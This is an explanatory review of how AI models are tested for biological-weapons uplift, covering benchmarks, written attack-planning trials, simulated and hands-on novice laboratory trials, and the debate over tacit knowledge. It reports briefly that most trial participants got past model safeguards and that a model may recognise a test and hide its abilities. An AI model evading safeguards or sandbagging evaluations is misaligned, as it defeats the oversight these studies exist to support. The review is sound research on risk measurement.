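Toxicologists can check a liver chip against drugs that have already injured patients, but people who test AI models for biological danger have no comparable list of attacks. Instead, they pick tasks that seem to need some of the abilities an attack would require, and measure how well a model, or a person using one, performs. AI companies call these tests evaluations. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers can rerun on each new model.

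An attack requires much more than an AI model with a high test score. An attacker would have to want to cause mass harm, know enough biology, make a workable plan, obtain materials and a place to work, carry out the laboratory work by hand and avoid being caught. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, drew on hundreds of papers to examine how far test results fall short of an estimate of real-world risk. How far they fall short depends on the kind of test.

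| Kind of test | Knowledge | Planning | Materials | Hands-on skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Yes | A little | No | No |
| Laboratory troubleshooting questions | Yes | Some | No | Only what people can put into words |
| Written plans | Yes | Yes | On paper | No |
| Simulated laboratory work | Yes | Yes | Supplied by the simulation | Simulated |

None of these tests measures intent, and they provide little evidence about escaping detection.

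### Question sets

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its makers intended it partly for research on "unlearning", which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares the main question sets. Ho and Berg thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz more than a real task.

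LAB-Bench is closer to laboratory work. It has 2,457 questions in eight categories, such as searching databases and extracting information from papers. FutureHouse, which made it, wants to automate scientific research and presents the questions as a measure of progress towards that goal, not of danger. In one category, the model has to find an error that FutureHouse put into a published laboratory protocol. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble the ones people really make. They also point out that someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol.

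By June 2025, leading models were scoring close to the maximum on both sets. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. In animal tests of drugs, toxic results were more informative than non-toxic ones, but toxicologists could check that against effects in people, whereas Ho and Berg had to rely on judgement.

Once models answer nearly everything correctly, a test also stops distinguishing between them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, examined this with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common form of the method, a model of ability θ completes a task of difficulty b with probability

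P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and a model's ability is 5 units above the difficulty, P is over 99%, and another correct answer reveals almost nothing. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk.

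### Laboratory troubleshooting

Experienced virologists know things that rarely appear in textbooks, such as the likely reasons an experiment has failed. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is meant to measure this tacit knowledge. A typical question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and lists several statements about it. Test-takers score only if they identify every correct statement and no others.

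Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that newer OpenAI model a score of about 61%. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's ability rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

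The experts' score understates their accuracy on individual statements because a question earns credit only if the test-taker judges every statement in it correctly. Suppose a question has five statements and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then r⁵, so a score of 22% corresponds to judging about 74% of the statements correctly, and a score of 61% to about 91%.

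These questions test more of what an attack would require than a quiz does, since they include some of what people learn at the bench. They cannot test purely manual skill. They are also multiple-choice, while problems in a real laboratory don't come with a list of possible answers. Developers have started to address this. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists an open-ended version of the LAB-Bench protocol questions alongside virology troubleshooting. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, because the charts and images in scientific papers may be less ambiguous than everyday results.

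### Written plans

Some evaluators give people a more complete problem and have experts grade the plans they write. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had 12 teams each spend 80 hours writing a plan for a biological attack, some with AI and some with only the internet. According to the online report *Bioweapons*, the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. With so few teams, the trial could have missed a small or moderate effect.

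OpenAI published a similar trial that year, with 100 people, half of whom had doctorates in biology. Those with access to GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but again the differences were not statistically significant. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's.

In Anthropic's 2025 trials, by contrast, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon did notably better with Claude than with only the internet. This contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which the company called precautionary because it could not clearly rule out the risk. But such trials sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants, and Anthropic did not publish the grading scheme, so Ho and Berg could not tell what a given score meant.

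A written plan has to connect steps that question sets test separately, and it may also have to cover how to get materials and equipment. But writing a plan doesn't test whether a supplier would refuse the order or whether the experiment would work. Graders can also mistake a fluent plan for a good one, which is a particular worry when an AI model has helped write it.

### Simulated laboratory work

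In some newer evaluations, the model runs the whole project without people. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research, and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes the description of that test. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a two-stage check of its first findings. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model designed the experiment, operated the instruments, handled samples, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the data, and nobody guided it after the run started.

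This test covers planning and execution together, which the other tests do not. However, the simulation assumed an advanced facility with plenty of resources. Such a facility might reduce an attacker's need for hands-on laboratory skill, but the attacker would need access to it. A simulated experiment also can fail only in ways its designers programmed, while real cells and equipment fail in many others. OpenAI has not yet decided what level of performance on this test would be concerning.

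### A trial with 57 novices

A model's score when tested alone does not show how much the model would help a person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured that help with 57 biology novices and eight sets of computer-based tasks.

Ten of the novices, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film, worked through six sets of questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one longer coding or design task, with or without AI. Time limits ran from an hour and a half to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers. Those working without AI had to avoid even the AI summaries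 in search results.

After statistical adjustment, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with AI of roughly 12% to 27%, starting from 5%.

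The average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives four examples, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical work with disease-causing organisms.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 5.4 | 23 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 4.0 | 31 points |
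| Coding task on DNA fragments | 17% | 78% | 4.7 | 61 points |
| Long virology design task | 58% | 53% | 0.9 | −5 points |

AI helped on all of the eight task sets except the long design task. Participants in both groups received the key scientific paper at the start of that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, some of the uplift on the other sets came from helping people find the right information rather than understand it. But only about 15 people did the long design task, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

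Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for a virology question and the experts had 15 to 30. Another weakness is that all the answers to the six question sets came from the same ten people. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting AI models, so they may have got more out of the models than most novices would.

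### Relative and absolute uplift

Let p₀ be the chance of success without AI and p₁ the chance with it. Relative uplift is p₁/p₀, and absolute uplift is p₁ − p₀. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, relative uplift was about 3.4 and absolute uplift about 12 percentage points, but novices with AI still got about 83% of the tasks wrong.

Relative uplift can look large when the starting point is low, and it depends heavily on how graders score the task. Under the same assumption of five independent statements per question, the novices' virology scores of 5% without AI and 28% with it correspond to judging about 55% and 77% of the statements correctly. Scoring the same answers by statement instead of by question therefore lowers the ratio from 5.4 to 1.4.

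A high baseline score limits how large the ratio can be. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company set five times that score as one sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg noticed that this would require a score of 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, the ratio could not exceed 4, so even perfect plans would have fallen short of the threshold.

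The parts of an attack that a test leaves out affect relative and absolute uplift differently. Suppose AI raises success at one stage of an attack from 5% to 17%, and a second stage, which the test omits, succeeds 10% of the time with or without AI. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing both rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. Relative uplift is still 3.4, but absolute uplift falls from 12 percentage points to 1.2.

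If AI instead raised the chance of success at each of three independent stages from 5% to 17%, the chance of completing all three would rise from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 200. The relative uplift would be 39-fold, but the absolute uplift would be less than half a percentage point. These figures are invented, and real stages are not independent, because someone who is good at one is more likely to be good at the next.

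If N people make an attempt, the expected number of extra successes is N(p₁ − p₀). Estimating harm requires both the number of people who would try, N, and the absolute uplift for the whole project, p₁ − p₀. The trial measured neither, so its 12 points do not show a 12-point rise in the chance of an attack.

### Why the models did better alone

On most of the question sets, models working alone scored higher than novices using AI. The scores were 49% and 25% on a set of molecular biology questions, and 61% and 42% on LAB-Bench. A model's score can therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with that model.

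Part of the reason seems to be that novices did not trust the models enough. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, but 83% of participants with AI tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Participants in both groups were also overconfident, and a confident mistake could waste weeks in a real laboratory. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it.

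One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But a few participants found some of these questions posted online, which could also explain the difference.

The gap between novices and models is not a dependable safeguard, because people may learn when to trust a model, and an AI agent that carries out a task by itself gives the user fewer chances to overrule a correct answer.

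Zhang and colleagues also report that 90% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They based this figure on whether participants mentioned difficulty in their written comments, which can miss obstacles that people didn't write down. About a quarter of participants with AI recorded at least one refusal. Safeguards have also changed since then. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his 2026 review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point.

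### Do the tests measure the right ability?

Researchers have no attacks to compare scores with, so they have to argue for construct validity by checking predictions about the scores. One prediction is that people who know virology should do better on a virology test than people who don't. Results from the Virology Capabilities Test fit this prediction, since experts scored 22% and novices with only the internet scored 5%, despite having more time.

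Models might still get high scores differently from experts, for example by noticing patterns in how the answers are written. SecureBio made a second version of the test that is more resistant to such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which is decent evidence that shortcuts do not explain its lead over the experts.

Neither result shows whether test scores predict success in a laboratory. The virologists who average 22% do virology for a living, so people can evidently do the work without answering most of these questions correctly. A model that scores 61% has more of the knowledge the test measures, but it may lack the other abilities that make virologists competent.

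Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because its questions target practical knowledge of work with viruses, but they are still wary of inferring uplift from multiple-choice answers. Some people doubt that chatbots add much danger, because the work takes physical skill learnt by practice and a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg reply that virologists do not seem to rate physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the danger is plausible and that Anthropic was largely right to take precautions.

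Their reply on laboratories has a drawback, because people who already work in one are usually not novices, so the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured in novices may not apply to them. They would probably start from a higher chance of success, which leaves less room for a large relative increase but could still allow a large absolute one.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends evaluations by comparing them with other kinds of evidence, which it ranks in four levels: theoretical arguments, evaluations on a computer, laboratory trials with people, and actual incidents. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun, while a laboratory trial large enough to be informative costs millions. Since new models appear every few months, researchers cannot repeat such a trial for each one. SecureBio compares evaluations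 to tests on cells in drug development, which are cheaper than trials in patients but less conclusive.

That comparison is reasonable on cost but overstates the validity of AI evaluations, because drug developers can check cell tests against known injuries in people. SecureBio acknowledges that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood.

SecureBio also argues that a low score can help rule out a danger, provided evaluators have done their best to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. Better tools or extra training can raise a model's score considerably. A model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do. A mistaken all-clear could be catastrophic, so SecureBio considers it far worse than a false alarm.

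This defence was more useful when models did badly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the typical expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests, so those tests can no longer rule out dangerous knowledge. For the clearest poor result in the GPT-6.2 system card, two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for new ideas about biological threats. They judged the model weak at combining known concepts into new threats, but they had deliberately used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. The exercise therefore gives little reassurance about what a determined specialist could get from the same model.

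## Do AI biology scores predict what people can do in a laboratory?

By mid-2025, leading AI models were outscoring most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. If those scores predict how much the models help people do laboratory work, novices with access to the models should be able to complete work that novices without access cannot. The largest test of that prediction is the trial by Hong and colleagues, most of whom work for the research nonprofit Active Site.

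### Eight weeks at the bench

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

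The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received a goal for each task but had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a poor result.

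Hong and colleagues chose their main outcome in advance. It was the share of each group that completed all three "core" tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. They counted the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. The table combines their ratios with the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
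|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the main outcome. None of these differences is statistically significant, since every interval includes 1. Cell culture came closest to significance. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture. That difference is significant, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks.

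### Nine successes

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

If the true chance of success in a group of 77 is 6%, luck alone will usually produce anywhere from one to nine successes. With that much variation possible in both groups, a trial of this size will often miss even a large difference between them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

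The trial is evidence against a very large effect. Taken alone, four successes in 77 are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2% to 13%, far below the 40% in the plan.

Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are similar, so the many successes in cell culture help to estimate the effect on harder tasks. They also accounted for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with roughly an 85% probability that it helps. For the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

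Hong and colleagues chose this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. The assumption that AI affects the tasks in similar ways is also open to doubt, given how differently the AI group did in cell culture and cloning.

A 1.4-fold benefit is much smaller than the one novices got on computer-based tasks. There, models of the same period multiplied their odds of success by 4.16, raising their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. The tasks, participants and time allowed all differed, so the contrast suggests that AI helps less with laboratory work, but doesn't measure how much less.

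### What forecasters expected

Most people who predicted the result expected AI to help much more than it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives their median forecasts for completing the core tasks.

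| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group instead of four. The trial is therefore good evidence against the typical forecast, though it does not rule out a doubling of the success rate.

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for beginners. But their two median forecasts imply that AI would make success only 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the pooled model's estimate. The groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

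Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once the forecasters knew the trial's results. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

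Forecasters evidently treat success at these harmless laboratory tasks as a loose surrogate for the danger of an outbreak, since a fivefold difference in success only about doubled their estimate of the risk. That relationship is their opinion, and there are no attacks to check it against.

### Getting further without finishing

Counting only finished tasks hides partial progress. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, from starting each task to meeting its final standard. A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached every step except the last step of cloning.

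That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are cumulative. Everyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the fourth, so a group that takes an early lead tends to keep it without further help. A statistical model that treats each task's steps as a single scale gives a better summary. It estimates an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

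AI seems to have helped most with getting started and following a routine. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. In cloning, the AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. An attacker with more than eight weeks might eventually turn an early lead into success, but the trial was too short to show whether that happens.

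Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. Between weeks two and eight, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that AI didn't help, because people who are struggling probably ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

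### Clumsy hands or wrong advice?

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot cannot teach through text. The original figures for cloning seemed to support this. Before joining any DNA, participants have to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable method of joining them. They can make both choices at a computer, so an AI model should be able to help. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the trial recorded 56 as requesting the correct ones, but only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA. The other 44 appeared to have had a sound design but failed at the laboratory work.

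Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. On their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method.

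| People in the AI group who | Original record | After the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| had the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| also used a method that could work | (not separately recorded) | 29 |
| succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original figures, 21% of people with a workable design succeeded in the laboratory, compared with 41% (12 of 29) in the corrected figures. In the AI group, 31 people failed because they took an unworkable design into the laboratory, while 17 had a workable design but failed to carry it out.

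The conversations show that many of the bad designs came from the models, which frequently gave incorrect advice and handled badly written prompts especially poorly. Hong and colleagues had noticed such errors too, but their coding did not show how many people went into the laboratory with a design that could not work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar weakness in the institute's own tests, where models from before late 2025 struggled to design this kind of DNA from start to finish.

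The reanalysis matters because the two explanations lead to different expectations about newer models. A model with better knowledge would help little if novices failed for lack of manual skill, but a model that gives correct advice could help a good deal if they failed because the advice was wrong. If 41% of all 60 had succeeded at cloning, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12.

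That figure is best treated as an upper limit. People who found the right design were probably more capable than those who didn't, so the others might have done worse at the bench even with a correct design. Using each person's last attempt could also exaggerate the importance of design. If someone started with a workable design, failed through clumsiness and then switched to an unworkable one, their failure would be attributed to design. Hands-on work also remained a serious obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed.

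The internet group, which had no AI advice, did about as well at cloning as the group that used AI (18% against 16%). On this task, the models were probably no more helpful than what people could find for themselves, but there is little sign that their bad advice made results much worse.

This finding is a bigger problem for using test scores as a surrogate than a lack of manual skill would have been, because written tests were already known not to measure manual skill. Participants had access to OpenAI's o3, one of the models that had outscored most virologists, but the help they got fell short at a step that required no laboratory work. Part of the reason may be that experts write test questions in technical language and include the details that matter, while a novice may not know which details those are or recognise a wrong answer.

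### The Los Alamos pilot

In a much smaller trial, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States came closer to watching such failures as they happened. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT. Over three days, the participants tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, and anyone who failed could try again.

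| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These differences amount to one or two people, so they could reflect a large benefit or none. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups more alike.

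The observations were more useful than the counts. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and camera features, and repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. They also found the voice and camera distracting and generally went back to text. The text-only model used in the trial itself seemed to avoid the red-button problem, but some people said its long answers slowed them down.

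Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should aim to describe how AI changes people's work rather than focus on tests of statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a single yes-or-no answer to mean much. They would divide a procedure into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even people who failed the previous segment. Observers would record the kinds of mistakes people made, and researchers could use the points where AI helped or misled participants to design cheaper tests for later models.

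The reanalysis of the Active Site trial is a good argument for describing what participants did, because success rates alone could not have revealed that 31 people had used an unworkable design. But description could not have replaced the comparison between groups. Only a fairly large control group could show that 55% of people without AI also managed cell culture. Observers who watched only the AI users would have seen many of them get useful instructions for it, and might not have guessed that so many people would succeed without AI.

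The task was also too easy in one trial and too hard in the other. At Los Alamos, three of the five people without AI completed the task, which left little room for AI to improve the result. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site's core sequence was close to that, but almost nobody could complete it with AI either. A very hard task gives a clear result only if AI helps a lot, and researchers cannot know in advance whether it will. Dividing the work into segments is a sensible precaution, because some segments are likely to be moderately difficult.

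### The dispute about tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to write down or teach. Many researchers think the need for it protects the public from untrained attackers, however much information a chatbot gives them. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a lack of skill holds untrained people back in biology more often than a lack of knowledge does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise describes lone actors with AI as still limited by their expertise and by physical work. The book *Barriers to Bioweapons* is a standard reference for this view.

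SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the need for tacit knowledge is a weaker protection than it sounds. One of their objections is that the term covers very different things: judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team. They prefer to ask how long each skill takes to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, that following a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but say that not every route to harm requires it.

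Jia and colleagues argue that ordinary people can learn the basic skills, citing the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a yearly genetic engineering competition. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those people had teachers, unlike an isolated attacker.

The Active Site trial is better evidence because nobody taught the participants. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture in eight weeks, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues on routine skills, but the trial gives them less support on longer projects. Only 12% of the internet group produced the virus, and under 7% completed the core sequence. Some of those failures were due to bad designs or lack of time,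 so they are not all evidence that tacit knowledge was a barrier, but they don't suggest that the whole sequence is easy either.

Much of the disagreement is about which attacker to worry about. A lone novice has to learn everything, and even routine skills take time. A group can divide the work among people who already have some of the skills, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that organised groups are better placed to turn information from AI into practical ability. Neither hands-on trial tested this, because everyone worked alone. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial, wrote for the research organisation METR (2026) that a trial with teams of experts would be considerably harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and there is no agreed standard for success when the work is new.

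### Models from 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and they expect future trials could find more uplift. This is plausible for cloning, where a correct design would remove a known obstacle. But the improvement in the models doesn't show how many more novices would finish, because novices would still have to do the bench work and complete the other two core tasks. SecureBio also develops tests of what models know, so it has some incentive to show that knowledge was the problem, though the corrected counts are based on the participants' own notebooks.

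Newer models still have trouble with the kind of judgement laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records from 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the scientists had to choose their next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge, but a novice would not know what hint to give. However, the criteria are based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice.

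UK AISI got more worrying results with earlier models, which did up to 90% better than human experts on its own troubleshooting tests. It also found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Graders scored the plans on paper, and the institute then checked a selection of protocols in a laboratory. The laboratory check makes the scoring more credible, but it does not show that the non-experts could have carried out their own plans.

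According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This does not necessarily contradict the Active Site result, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks with AI, and about as many did so without it. Success with AI is evidence of uplift only if fewer people succeed without it, and the published summary of the institute's studies gives no such comparison for the hands-on work. An eight-person laboratory study by Anthropic, listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), found no evidence of uplift, but a study that small could easily miss it.

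No large hands-on trial of 2026 models seems to have reported results by early December. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, the AI company Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. For Beam itself, it ran a written trial in which novices had five hours to plan a hypothetical biological weapon using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison measures how much Beam adds to the help already available, but Reflection acknowledges that the trial doesn't test laboratory skill or whether the plans would work.

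Trials are scarce more because of the labor they require than because of their cost. Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but says the trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work. He also cautions that such a trial could underestimate what AI can do, since many participants were slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

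After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only modest progress. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis showed how many people had been working from a bad design.

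## Which checks do crash testing and toxicology have that AI evaluation lacks?

The Active Site trial let researchers compare one surrogate, a model's score on written questions, with another, novices' success at harmless laboratory work. Crash researchers and toxicologists also compare surrogates, but they have other checks they can use when the surrogates disagree. The table shows to what extent each field has five checks. Its last column covers only tests for biological danger.

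| Check | Crash testing | Toxicology | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data at harmless levels | Exists: volunteers in mild impacts | Exists: volunteers who take low doses | Partly exists: volunteers doing harmless tasks |
| Matched tests on two surrogates | Exists: dummy and cadaver in the same impact | Exists: cells and animals exposed to the same chemical | Partly exists: models and novices answering the same questions |
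| Field data | Exists: crash investigations | Exists for medicines, partly exists for other chemicals | Absent |
| Known mechanism | Partly exists: better for ribs than for brains | Partly exists: good for some poisons, poor for others | Partly exists: the stages are known, the main obstacle is disputed |
| A target that stays the same | Partly exists: bodies stay the same, restraints change | Partly exists: bodies stay the same, types of drug change | Absent: models, users and tools all change |

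Payne and colleagues describe volunteer impacts below the pain threshold, and the National Research Council describes doses too low to cause symptoms. Neither is a good guide to severe harm, but impact speed and dose each run on a single scale from harmless to fatal, so researchers can see how far they are extrapolating. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues also did harmless work, but no such scale runs from that work to an attack.

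Crash testing and toxicology both use matched tests. Lee and Craig paired 37 cadaver tests with dummy tests in the same conditions, and OECD's experts compared cell tests with the mouse test on many of the same chemicals. In AI evaluation, Zhang and colleagues did something similar by giving the same biology questions to novices and to models working alone. There is less evidence on whether models' scores on written tests predict how much they help people in a laboratory. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch freely between models, so the results don't establish whether higher-scoring models helped more.

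Crash researchers have compared the THOR dummy's predictions with 5,083 real crashes, and Clark and Steger-Hartmann used more than 1.6 million reports of adverse drug effects. Field data can reveal faults that other checks miss. For example, THOR had performed well in comparisons with cadavers before insurance researchers found that deeper compression of its chest was associated with fewer injuries on the road.

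Knowledge of mechanisms is incomplete in all three fields. Researchers know in detail how aflatoxin causes cancer, but the developers of TGN1412 did not know which of the monkeys' cells to check. Measures of brain injury still depend on data from skull fractures and animal experiments. Turner could list what an attacker would need for a biological attack, but researchers disagree about which of those requirements stop people, as the dispute over tacit knowledge shows.

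Human bodies change little from decade to decade, so old cadaver tests still provide useful data about bones even though seat belts and airbags have changed. In AI evaluation, the model, its users' skill and the tools they could use instead can all change within a year.

### Too few attacks to count

Suppose AI-assisted biological attacks happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in four years is

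e^(−4r)

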